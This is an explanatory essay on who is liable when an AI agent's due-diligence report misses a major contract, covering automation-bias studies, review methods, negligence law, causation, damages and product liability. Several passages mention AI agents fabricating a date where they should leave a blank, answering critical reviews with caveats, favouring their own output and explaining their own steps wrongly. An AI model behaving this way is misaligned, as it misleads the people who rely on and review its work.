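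*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the experts moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. Because that total includes cases in which the AI was right, wrong advice misled the experts more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it seems to have made them larger.

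In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. Training may explain the difference, or the academy may select people who are harder to mislead.

Older results vary more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker effects or none. That is reassuring when a manager's name is on the report, but less so when the manager has only ten minutes to review it. A 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are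 under mental strain.

Adding an expert does not automatically produce better work than the AI would produce alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials with doctors:

- In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 scored well by itself.
- In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.
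- In 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

These trials scored the doctors' final answers and did not count how many AI mistakes the doctors noticed. The results still suggest that a manager's approval is weak evidence that a report is better than the AI agent's draft.

Checks on AI work should be compared with checks on human work, which are not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

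Showing the reviewer more information only sometimes helps. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task. A manager can easily check a quoted end date with a page number, but would have to read the contracts to judge a paragraph on why the customer base is secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

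There is less reason to rely on general warnings. Webb, the supervising lawyer in *Hill*, had read one and still didn't check the letter. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its answer. Before opening the draft, the manager could write down which customers matter most to the price.

### What each check can find

The table compares the cost of three checks on a hypothetical report with 100 citations that each take three minutes to verify. The time for redoing the work is the average for a professional in the *DeepFinance* tasks.

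| Check | One report | 1,000 reports | Does it find the missing contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim the draft | 10 minutes | 167 hours | No |
| Verify every citation | 5 hours | 5,000 hours | No |
| Redo the work | 27.1 hours | 27,100 hours | Probably, unless it is a scanned file under a misleading name |

Redoing everything would keep 16 analysts busy all year, so the consultancy would save nothing by using an AI agent. Verifying every citation would take three people, and they would still miss the contract.

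Checking a sample takes less time. Suppose 16 of the 100 citations are wrong, roughly the rate in *OpenBioRQ*. A manager who verifies ten at random, which takes half an hour, has an 84% chance of finding at least one bad citation. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a report is unreliable, but it leaves most of the errors in place, because the sample will contain fewer than two of the 16 on average. Checking citations also can't reveal the missing contract.

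Auditors deal with this by tracing entries in the accounts back to documents, to find false entries, and tracing documents forward to the accounts, to find missing ones. The manager could take the ten largest customers from the seller's sales ledger and look for each in the report. The customer behind £250,000 of profit would probably be on the list, and the manager would see that the report did not mention its contract. The check might take another half hour. It would work less well if the contract was a scanned image filed as an old office lease. The manager would then find a large customer with no written contract, and might accept that it places orders as needed.

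Linking each statement to a passage in a source makes citations quicker to verify but doesn't by itself help a reviewer find omissions. A fixed form can help with that. If the report has to give an end date for each of the ten largest customers' contracts, a missed contract leaves a blank that even a hurried manager can see. However, an AI agent that tends to guess may fill in a date instead of leaving the blank.

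Recalculation finds arithmetic errors and reported results that the AI agent's own code does not produce. It will not find a wrong input if the reviewer starts from the same input. Anyone who reran GPT-6 Astra's experiment with the same output limit would probably see the same failures. To find a wrong input, the reviewer has to check the input itself, for example by taking the profit from the company's accounts and asking how much of it will last.

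### A second AI agent as checker

A second AI agent could check each report for a few dollars, and some evidence suggests it would find real problems. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended accepting a paper. But the AI agents doing the research mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and nobody with the power to stop the project was reading the reviews. At the consultancy, the checker's objections should go to the manager as well as to the AI agent that wrote the draft.

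Asking an AI agent to revise its own report can make it worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports from one system, Sonar DR, had no citations after the system reflected on its drafts and rewrote them. Reports from OpenAI's research product lost an average of 7.0 supported claims each when revised. A reviewer who has approved a first draft therefore has to check the revised one too.

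Two AI agents that use the same model may also miss the same errors. They share the same training, so a document that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Onweller and colleagues note that AI judges also tend to favour their own output.

Suppose the consultancy's AI agent misses a major contract in 50 of its 1,000 reports, and 40 of those errors come from copying a seller's summary. A second AI agent that catches four out of five omissions, whatever their cause, would leave 10. If it also relied on the sellers' summaries, it would catch none of the 40 and eight of the other 10, leaving 42. These figures are invented, but the consultancy could measure its own by planting errors in old data rooms and counting how many both agents miss.

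Using a model from another developer should help if its weaknesses are different, but they may not be. Misleading documents badly hurt the accuracy of all four models in the *DRNOISE* experiment. It may be more useful to give the checker a different job, such as listing the major contracts from the data room without seeing the draft or the seller's summary. The manager could then compare the two lists. *Trusting the Tool* tests a similar arrangement for finding software security flaws, in which a model commits to its own answer before it sees a scanning tool's output.

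### The moral crumple zone

If the client sues, the consultancy may be tempted to blame the manager who approved the report. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

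One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

The consultancy could easily put its manager in that position. Suppose its policy requires one manager to verify every statement in 1,000 reports a year. At five hours per report, that is 5,000 hours of work for someone who works about 1,700 hours a year. The manager will have to skip most of it and will be in breach of the policy whenever something goes wrong. Even a manager who verified every statement would not have found the missing contract.

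Negligence law gives the manager some protection because it requires only reasonable care. But a court looks at the report after the loss, when everyone knows which file mattered, and ten minutes spent on that file would have been enough to catch the error. The manager's employer and colleagues may judge the manager more harshly than a court would.

The best reply to Elish is that the duty can fall on the firm that designed the review. The consultancy chose the AI agent, the number of reports and the time allowed for each. If a competent manager would have missed the error under those conditions, a court can hold the firm responsible. The High Court moved towards this position in *Ayinde* when it told the heads of legal organisations to take practical measures themselves.

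This reply doesn't excuse everyone involved. Webb owned the firm, and he or a colleague could have looked up the invented case in minutes. Whether it excuses a firm also depends on what the firm could have known. If the developer changed the AI agent without telling anyone, the consultancy might itself be taking the blame for something it had little chance to prevent. But it can usually find out how well its own review works. If it left contracts out of 20 old reports as a test and its managers caught the omissions in only two, it would have little excuse for relying on the same review for the next client.

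## Professional negligence: what the client was owed

The client's third route is to claim that the consultancy broke its own promise to use reasonable care and skill. If the contract doesn't address the point, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds that promise. The client has to show that the review of the data room fell below that standard, but doesn't have to identify who made the mistake. It can claim in both contract and the tort of negligence. The scope of an adviser's responsibility is the same in both, according to the lead judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021).

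Who made the error matters less here than in vicarious liability, but it can still matter. If a junior copied the seller's summary without opening the supply contract, the junior's carelessness is the consultancy's failure, and a court need not ask how well the consultancy was run. If an AI agent copied the summary, a court could hold that the consultancy promised a skilled reading of the contracts and didn't provide one, regardless of who or what did the copying. Or the court could treat the agent as a tool and ask only whether the people who chose, used and checked it took reasonable care.

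The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement treats AI as a tool. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a patient could therefore face the defence that there was no breach, if the clinician reasonably relied on AI output that was wrong. A client with a contract seems to have a better answer to that defence than the patient, because it bought a skilled reading of the files. English courts have not yet decided the point. The no-breach defence also only helps firms whose people were careful, and the manager in version B spent ten minutes on the draft.

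### The competent professional

The English standard comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after a doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and staff did not restrain him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions, and the jury found for the hospital. Under the *Bolam* rule, according to Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho v City & Hackney Health Authority* (1998), the House of Lords added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

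English judges apply the same test to accountants, surveyors and other advisers. If three experienced consultants testified that managers at good firms routinely spend ten minutes reviewing an AI agent's draft, that would help the consultancy under *Bolam*. The client could rely on *Bolitho* to answer that a skim cannot reveal a contract the draft leaves out, whereas looking up the ten largest customers takes half an hour and could save £2 million. The consultancy would struggle to give a logical reason for omitting that check, no matter how many other firms omit it.

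In the United States, section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* requires professionals to use the skill and knowledge that members of their profession in good standing normally have. Courts can also find a common practice careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts have usually given doctors more freedom than tug owners to set their own standards.

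### Inexperience, and asking for help

Inexperience does not lower the standard. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), a premature baby received too much oxygen in a specialist hospital unit. The Court of Appeal held that a hospital doctor must show the skill appropriate to the post, as UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017) explains. The blog compares this with the rule that a learner driver must drive as well as a competent one. The role can also raise the standard, for example when a registrar, a doctor still training as a specialist, performs surgery that a consultant would normally do (Clinical Negligence Blog, *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust*, 2017).

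By the same reasoning, the consultancy can't excuse a poor report by pointing out that its AI agent was new or cost only a few dollars. The client was entitled to the work of a competent analyst. If the AI agent also judged which earnings would last, a job firms normally give to senior staff, the client was entitled to a senior analyst's skill on that question.

*Wilsher* also protects a novice who asks for help. The junior doctor put a tube into a vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading, and asked a registrar to check its position. The registrar missed the mistake too. Lord Justice Glidewell said that an inexperienced doctor who seeks help when it may be needed will often have done enough, even after making a mistake. The junior was therefore not negligent, but the registrar was, and the hospital was liable for the registrar's negligence.

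Asking for help doesn't excuse failures in the basics. Levy's *Wilsher revisited* describes how a later case, *FB*, treated taking a history and examining the patient as core skills for any doctor. Opening the files in a folder called "Material contracts" is surely a core skill for an analyst.

An AI agent could ask for help by stopping to report that 14 of the 212 files contain no readable text and that a person should open them. The AI agent has no duty to discharge, but its warning would put the manager in the registrar's position, and a manager who ignored the 14 files would find the report very hard to defend. Without a warning, the client could ask why the consultancy had chosen or set up an AI agent that skips unreadable files without reporting them. Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, who dissented in *Wilsher*, thought a hospital might be directly at fault for staffing a unit with doctors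 without the necessary skill. The same argument applies to a firm that gives a job to unsuitable software.

The consultancy can't depend on such warnings alone. An AI agent may not detect its own mistakes, and a manager who receives 60 warnings per report will probably stop reading them. Some rules, such as having a person open every file without readable text, should apply whether or not the agent issues a warning.

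### How using an AI agent can be a breach

The UK statement applies the ordinary duty of care to professionals who use AI. Reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", in a phrase that Clyde & Co quotes. A judge would therefore want expert evidence specifically about due diligence, since practice in law or medicine might be quite different.

The consultancy may have chosen an unsuitable tool. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the drafters' example of a professional who uses an AI system for client work without proper due diligence, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. The drafters also expect the professional to test the system enough to show that it suits the task. For this data room, that would include testing it on scanned files.

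The manager may also have understood too little about the tool. According to the drafters, professionals must be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how their AI works. Knowing that an AI agent may rely on a search snippet without opening the document is much more useful than knowing the mathematics behind the model, which the manager doesn't need. Clyde & Co expects poor understanding to support an argument that the professional could not have exercised reasonable care.

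A professional who does not oversee an AI system's output is also "likely to be found negligent", according to a statement quoted by Legal Futures, and oversight may include identifying the risk of errors and dealing with it. The manager in version B did look at the draft, so the dispute would be over whether the manager checked it enough.

Some breaches on the drafters' list would not help this client. Putting confidential files into an insecure system is highly likely to be a breach, but it did not cause the overpayment. Failing to tell the client about the AI agent may also be a breach, but it would matter to this claim only if the client would have insisted on a fuller check had it known. Disclosure would not have protected the consultancy either. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* points out that telling a client about AI does not excuse carelessness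 in deciding to use it or in selecting the tool.

### When a firm should have used AI

A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the drafters' three examples:

- a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review
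- a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for a large volume of documents

The third example is fairly similar to a data room, and it could change the result in version A for the scanned contract that a careful junior missed. If competent consultancies now routinely use software that reads scanned images, the firm may have been careless in leaving the junior to search without it.

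The client would have to prove that competent firms do this and that the software would have found the contract. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, thinks it is unclear how such a standard will develop, because adoption and resources vary so much within a profession. A&O Shearman, in *AI liability*, asks whether the choice between several adequate tools should be left to the professional's judgement, and expects liability mainly where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. Missing a scanned contract worth £2 million to the buyer would be such a difference.

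Clients' expectations may change faster than the law. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos describes one school of thought, which holds that clients will soon refuse to pay people for legal tasks that AI can do. If that happens in due diligence, a firm that reviews every document without AI will have to justify its fees as well as explain anything it missed.

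### How professional guidance shapes the standard

Judges often look at a profession's own guidance to decide what competent members do. Surveyors have had detailed rules on AI since 9 March 2026, when a standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) took effect. The standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Pullinger and Rowlands expect judges to take RICS standards into account.

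The AI rules apply when an AI output, such as a document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report, has a material impact on a surveying service. Before using such a system, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. Before buying one, it must ask the supplier in writing about matters including the training data and the supplier's liability, and must record how much testing the system has had. It must also keep a risk register and review it at least quarterly.

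A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for the use of each output that matters. The surveyor, or someone they supervise, writes down the assumptions behind the output, any concerns about its reliability, whether those concerns could be reduced, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. In *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*, Sawhney, Storey and Bagust give the example of an AI lease summary that misses how an unusual break clause affects the client. They expect the surveyor to identify omissions as well as decide whether the summary is reliable.

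Firms that produce outputs in high volume may check random samples, because scrutinising every output would generally be disproportionate, but they remain accountable for each one. Sampling makes sense for 50,000 automated valuations at a few pounds each, but it would be a weak excuse for not reading a £40,000 report that a company purchase depends on.

The RICS standard does not bind the consultancy, which is not a surveying firm, but a judge might still use it as evidence of what a careful adviser can reasonably do. The consultancy could reply that its own profession has no such custom, and that RICS wrote its rules to protect surveyors' reputation as well as to describe existing practice. A judge might also consult the UK statement, but Matthew Lavy chaired its drafting committee and sat on the working group for the RICS standard, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence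 of a general professional view than it might appear.

Written records can help either side. If the manager had noted that the AI agent was reliable on typed files and that a colleague had opened the scans, the note would support a defence. If the manager had noted that nobody had tested the agent on scans, and the firm did nothing further, the note would show that the firm knew about the danger and accepted it.

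### Would proper care have made a difference?

After proving a breach, the client has to show that it would have avoided the loss but for that breach. That means showing that someone taking proper care would have found the contract, and that the client would then have offered less or withdrawn. The client must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

Whether AI's opacity makes causation hard to prove depends on which breach the client alleges. If the complaint is that the manager failed to compare the report with the list of customers, the court only has to decide what the manager would have seen, and nobody has to explain why the AI agent skipped the contract. If the complaint is that the consultancy gave poor instructions or chose the wrong AI agent, the court has to estimate what better instructions or a different agent would have produced.

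The UK statement suggests using experiments to test causation. An expert could run the AI agent on the same data room 100 times with the original instructions and 100 times with an instruction to open every contract. If the agent finds the supply contract in 30 of the original runs and 90 of the others, the better instruction would probably have prevented the loss. If it finds the contract in only 45 of the runs with the better instruction, the client fails to prove causation, because the agent would still have missed the contract more often than not. Under the ordinary English test for causation, it is not enough that the breach made the loss more likely.

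Such an experiment needs the same version of the AI agent, the same files and similar settings. The developer may have withdrawn the model by the time of a trial, in which case the expert would have to argue that a later one behaves similarly.

English law's exceptions to the but-for test would seldom help a client like this one. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Scientific evidence could not establish whose asbestos was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough to prove each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not used this approach outside personal injury, as A&O Shearman notes. *Wilsher* shows that the ordinary rule can be strict even for a patient. The baby's blindness could have come from the excess oxygen or from four other factors linked to premature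 birth, according to E-lawresources' *Willsher v Essex Area Health Authority*. The House of Lords allowed the health authority's appeal.

The exception for material contribution to damage is a little more promising. Mishcon de Reya describes it as covering several parties whose breaches together caused one harm, when no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Suppose the client also hired a law firm and an accountancy firm, and all three advisers carelessly missed the supply contract. The client's board would have cut its offer only if at least two of them had warned it. Each adviser could argue that its own warning would have changed nothing, and the exception could stop all three from escaping liability on that ground. The drafters see no reason in principle why it should not apply to harms caused by AI.

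### What an AI agent's log can prove

An AI agent's log can record its instructions and searches, the files it opened, the text it received and the drafts it wrote. The table gives three possible findings about the supply contract.

| What the log records | The client's best argument | The consultancy's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent never opened the file | The instructions or the check should have covered every major contract | The file had a misleading name, and a careful search would have missed it too |
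| It opened the file but received no text | The consultancy should have tested scans and sent unreadable files to a person | The AI agent raised no error, and earlier tests on scans had gone well |
| It read the end date but left it out of the report | A comparison with the file would have exposed the omission | A reasonable sample of the files did not include this one |

The log is a less reliable guide to why the AI agent took a step, since the agent's explanation may be wrong. It also doesn't show how well the manager reviewed the work, unless the firm's document system recorded how long the manager had the draft and the source files open. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used an AI tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output and why they agreed with it. Most of that advice would also suit a consultant.

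English courts can order each side to disclose relevant documents, including those that harm its own case. But a client normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and the consultancy's AI service might delete its logs after 30 days. According to the UK statement, courts will probably deal with missing records by drawing inferences, or by treating the claimant's evidence more favourably if the defendant caused the uncertainty by failing to keep records.

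A court did something similar in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed in its duty to measure noise levels on its ships. A consultancy's duty to keep an AI agent's logs is less clear, unless a contract or a professional rule requires it. The client would therefore be wise to ask for the logs when it receives the report, or to require the consultancy to keep them from the start.

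The European Commission proposed firmer rules in its AI Liability Directive of 2022. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence if the claimant had made a plausible case and had already made proportionate attempts to get the evidence. A defendant who disobeyed would have been presumed to have broken its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

The proposal would also have let courts apply a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the claimant would find the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

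The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which would have done little for the client in version B. The proposal covered only claims outside contract, and due diligence is not among the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act. Its preamble also excluded cases where a human had considered an AI system's advice before acting, on the ground that a claimant can trace such harm to the human in the ordinary way. The manager's ten-minute skim might therefore have excluded the claim. The presumption would have been more useful to someone harmed by an AI system that acted with no human in between.

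### How much of the loss the firm must pay

A firm that caused a loss does not necessarily have to pay all of it. In *Manchester Building Society*, the accountancy firm Grant Thornton told a small lender in 2006 that it could use a method called hedge accounting. The method made the lender's finances look less volatile, so it appeared to need less of the capital that regulators require. The lender relied on this advice and entered into long-term interest-rate contracts called swaps. Grant Thornton discovered its error in 2013, and the lender had to close the swaps early at a cost of over £32 million. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal refused to make Grant Thornton pay that cost, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed.

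Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, who gave the lead judgment, said a court should look at the purpose of the advice to identify the risk that the adviser's duty was meant to guard against, then ask whether the loss came from that risk. Grant Thornton knew that the lender wanted to find out whether it could afford the swaps under the capital rules. It could not, and the loss followed from that. Grant Thornton would not have had to pay for a loss caused by another party to a swap going bankrupt.

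The judges mention an older example in which a doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that a bad knee is fit for an expedition. The mountaineer goes and is injured in an avalanche, for reasons unrelated to the knee. The mountaineer would have stayed at home without the bad advice, but the doctor is not liable because the duty was only to protect against the dangers of a weak knee.

In the consultancy's case, suppose the target company reported an annual profit of £1.5 million, so the client paid £12 million. Without the £250,000 from the supply contract, the company was worth £10 million. After the purchase, a new competitor took other customers for reasons unrelated to the missing contract, and the company's value fell by another £3 million to £7 million. The consultancy was careless, and the client would have acted on a correct report.

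| If the report had been correct | Firm retained to advise on the whole purchase | Firm retained only to list contracts and their end dates |
|---|---|---|
| The client would have bought for £10 million | £2 million | £2 million |
| The client would not have bought at all | £5 million | £2 million |

If the client would have bought for £10 million without the error, it would still have suffered the £3 million loss caused by the competitor. The error therefore cost it only the £2 million it overpaid, whatever the firm's role.

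If the client would not have bought at all, its full loss is £12 million minus £7 million, or £5 million. A firm that guided the whole decision is responsible for all of that loss, including the part caused by the competitor. If the firm only listed contracts, it is responsible for the consequences of the list being wrong. As a cross-check, a court can consider what would have happened if the list had been right and the supply contract had been secure. The company's value would still have fallen from £12 million to £9 million, so £3 million of the loss is unrelated to the list, and the firm that only listed contracts is responsible for the other £2 million.

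Most due diligence falls somewhere between these roles, and what the firm knew about the client's plans can matter a lot. Suppose the client had said its bank required lasting profits of at least £1.3 million, and asked the consultancy to confirm that the company met this condition. The true figure was £1.25 million, and the client later had to spend £400,000 to replace the loan. That cost would probably fall within the consultancy's duty, just as the cost of closing the swaps fell within Grant Thornton's.

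A narrow purpose can also reduce the damages to zero. If the client wanted the list only to know whom to notify of the new owner after the sale, the consultancy did not take on the risk that the client would use it to set a price. All of these figures are the same whether a junior or an AI agent made the list.

### A client who relied blindly

A court can reduce damages if the client's own carelessness contributed to its loss. Grant Thornton had to pay only half of the lender's loss, because the lender had been overly ambitious in matching its swaps to its mortgages. The UK statement applies the same defence to AI. Mishcon de Reya repeats the statement's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

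The client paid £40,000 for a report it could rely on, so relying on it was not careless in itself. To show carelessness, the consultancy would need further evidence, such as an email in which the client's own lawyers had mentioned the supply contract's end date, or a warning on the report's first page that nobody had read the scanned files. In claims against developers, the drafters expect this defence to arise mostly with commercial users, for example when a user ignores warnings or does not step in after errors appear. A consultancy might try to use the same defence by printing "AI-generated: please verify" on every page, but a court should be slow to accept that a client was careless for not repeating the work it had just bought.

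The award can depend on whether the court deducts for the client's own fault before or after it applies the limit on the professional's liability. In *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways* (2000), a lender lost about £612,000 on a property that a valuer had overvalued by £500,000. The lender was 20% to blame because it had lent imprudently. The House of Lords took the 20% off the full loss, which left about £489,000. That was below the £500,000 limit on the valuer's liability, so the lender recovered the full £489,000. Taking 20% off the limit instead would have left £400,000.

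Suppose the client would not have gone ahead with the purchase, and was 25% to blame for its £5 million loss because it had ignored obvious signs of the new competitor. Reducing the loss by 25% leaves £3.75 million. A firm that advised on the whole purchase pays that amount, while a firm that only listed contracts still pays £2 million, because its limit is lower than the reduced loss. If the client was instead careless about the supply contract itself, the court would probably reduce the £2 million by 25%, to £1.5 million.

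The defence does not apply to a claim for breach of a strict contractual promise. If the consultancy had guaranteed a complete list of contracts, the client could recover in full under the guarantee even if the client had also been careless.

### The bank and other outsiders

The bank that helped finance the purchase has no contract with the consultancy, so it has to show that the consultancy owed it a duty in tort. English law first accepted such a duty for careless statements in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a customer could pay its bills, and the customer's bank gave a favourable reference. The customer then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case, because the customer's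 bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

*Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990) limits this duty to the purpose for which the work was prepared. Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that it said were badly wrong. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty for its investment decisions. They had prepared their report to help shareholders oversee the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The auditors could foresee that investors would read the accounts, but that alone did not create a duty.

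An American court worried about the same problem earlier, in *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). Auditors supplied 32 signed copies of a rubber importer's balance sheet, and a lender relied on one, but the importer was insolvent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". New York still requires the outsider to have a relationship with the adviser that is close to a contract, including some conduct that links the two.

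Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which is more generous. The adviser can be liable to a limited group of people whom it intends to guide, or whom it knows its client intends to guide. Those people must have relied on the information in the transaction the adviser had in mind, or a substantially similar one.

Suppose the consultancy knew that the client would show its report to a bank to finance this purchase, but did not know which bank. Section 552 would probably cover the bank that lent the money. A New York court would probably require more, such as a meeting or letters between the consultancy and the bank. An English court would look at the purpose of the report and at any disclaimer. Many due diligence reports state that only the client may rely on them, and an adviser who agrees to let a bank rely on the report often signs a separate letter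 saying so. Another investor who found the report online two years later would almost certainly lose under all three approaches.

The consultancy's use of an AI agent should make little difference to whether the bank can sue. The UK statement similarly says that a radiologist owes the patient a duty with or without AI. The bank must also have lost money of its own. If it lent £6 million against a company still worth £7 million, it may get everything back, even though its customer has lost £5 million.

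## The developer's share, and how a loss is divided

The client in version B never dealt with the AI agent's developer but may want compensation from it, especially if the consultancy has ten staff and little insurance. If the consultancy owes the client £2 million, it too has a reason to involve the developer, and it will argue that much of the fault lay in software it could not inspect or alter. A court will usually follow the consultancy's contract with the developer if it settles who pays. The client is not a party to that contract, so it has to show that the developer supplied a defective product or was careless, and both claims are hard to win when the only harm is financial.

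### Defective products and wrong information

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without a contract and, in its strict form, without proof of carelessness. American courts usually sort defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle.
- A design defect affects every unit. The claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
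- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger or how to avoid it.

The missing supply contract seems to fit a design defect claim better than a manufacturing defect claim. If the AI agent copied the seller's summary because of how it was trained, it would do the same for every customer, so nothing departed from the design. To support a design claim, the client's expert could describe a version that compares each summary with the underlying contracts, or one that stops when it finds a file without readable text, and show that it would have cost a little more per task. For a warning claim, the client would need evidence that the developer knew or should have known about this tendency and didn't warn customers.

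The bigger obstacle is the type of loss, since product liability covers injury to people and damage to their other property, but not the financial loss from a disappointing purchase. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that chartered oil tankers sued the maker of turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the repair costs and lost income were a matter for contract law. The client's £2 million is likewise a loss from a disappointing purchase.

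Courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But in *Aetna Casualty & Surety v Jeppesen* (1981), the same court had treated a pilot's chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side at very different scales, but the two drawings appeared to share one scale. The court later held the same chart-maker liable for accurately reproducing a faulty landing procedure that the government had issued.

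In *Winter*, the court explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be treated like the charts. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in a lawsuit that a mother brought over a companion chatbot after her son's death. The judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

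An AI agent's report resembles both the charts and the mushroom book. A table of contract end dates is close to a chart, because a busy professional relies on each entry without working it out again. A paragraph about why the customer base is secure is closer to the mushroom book. The later chart case could help the client, because an AI agent that faithfully copies a seller's misleading summary has done much the same thing as the chart-maker. But the chart cases followed fatal crashes, whereas a client that persuaded a court to treat the AI agent as a product would still have only a financial loss.

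### The new EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Several of its rules would help someone suing over an AI agent. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, and a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose it. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. Nor can it use a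 contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

The client in version B gets none of this, because only natural persons can claim, not a company that overpaid for another company or the bank that lent it the money. The directive also covers only three kinds of loss: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. A claimant can recover financial losses that follow from one of these, such as wages lost after an injury, but not a financial loss alone.

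If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim under the directive, but a consultancy whose client files are deleted does not. A retired teacher who invests £50,000 because the agent wrongly reported that a failing company was sound is eligible to claim under the directive, but not for that kind of loss. The directive's preamble lists pure economic loss among the harms that do not trigger liability, and states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken that view of printed advice in the *Krone* case (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

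The directive leaves national rules on contract and negligence in place, so a client in Munich or Paris would sue the consultancy under those rules, as an English client would.

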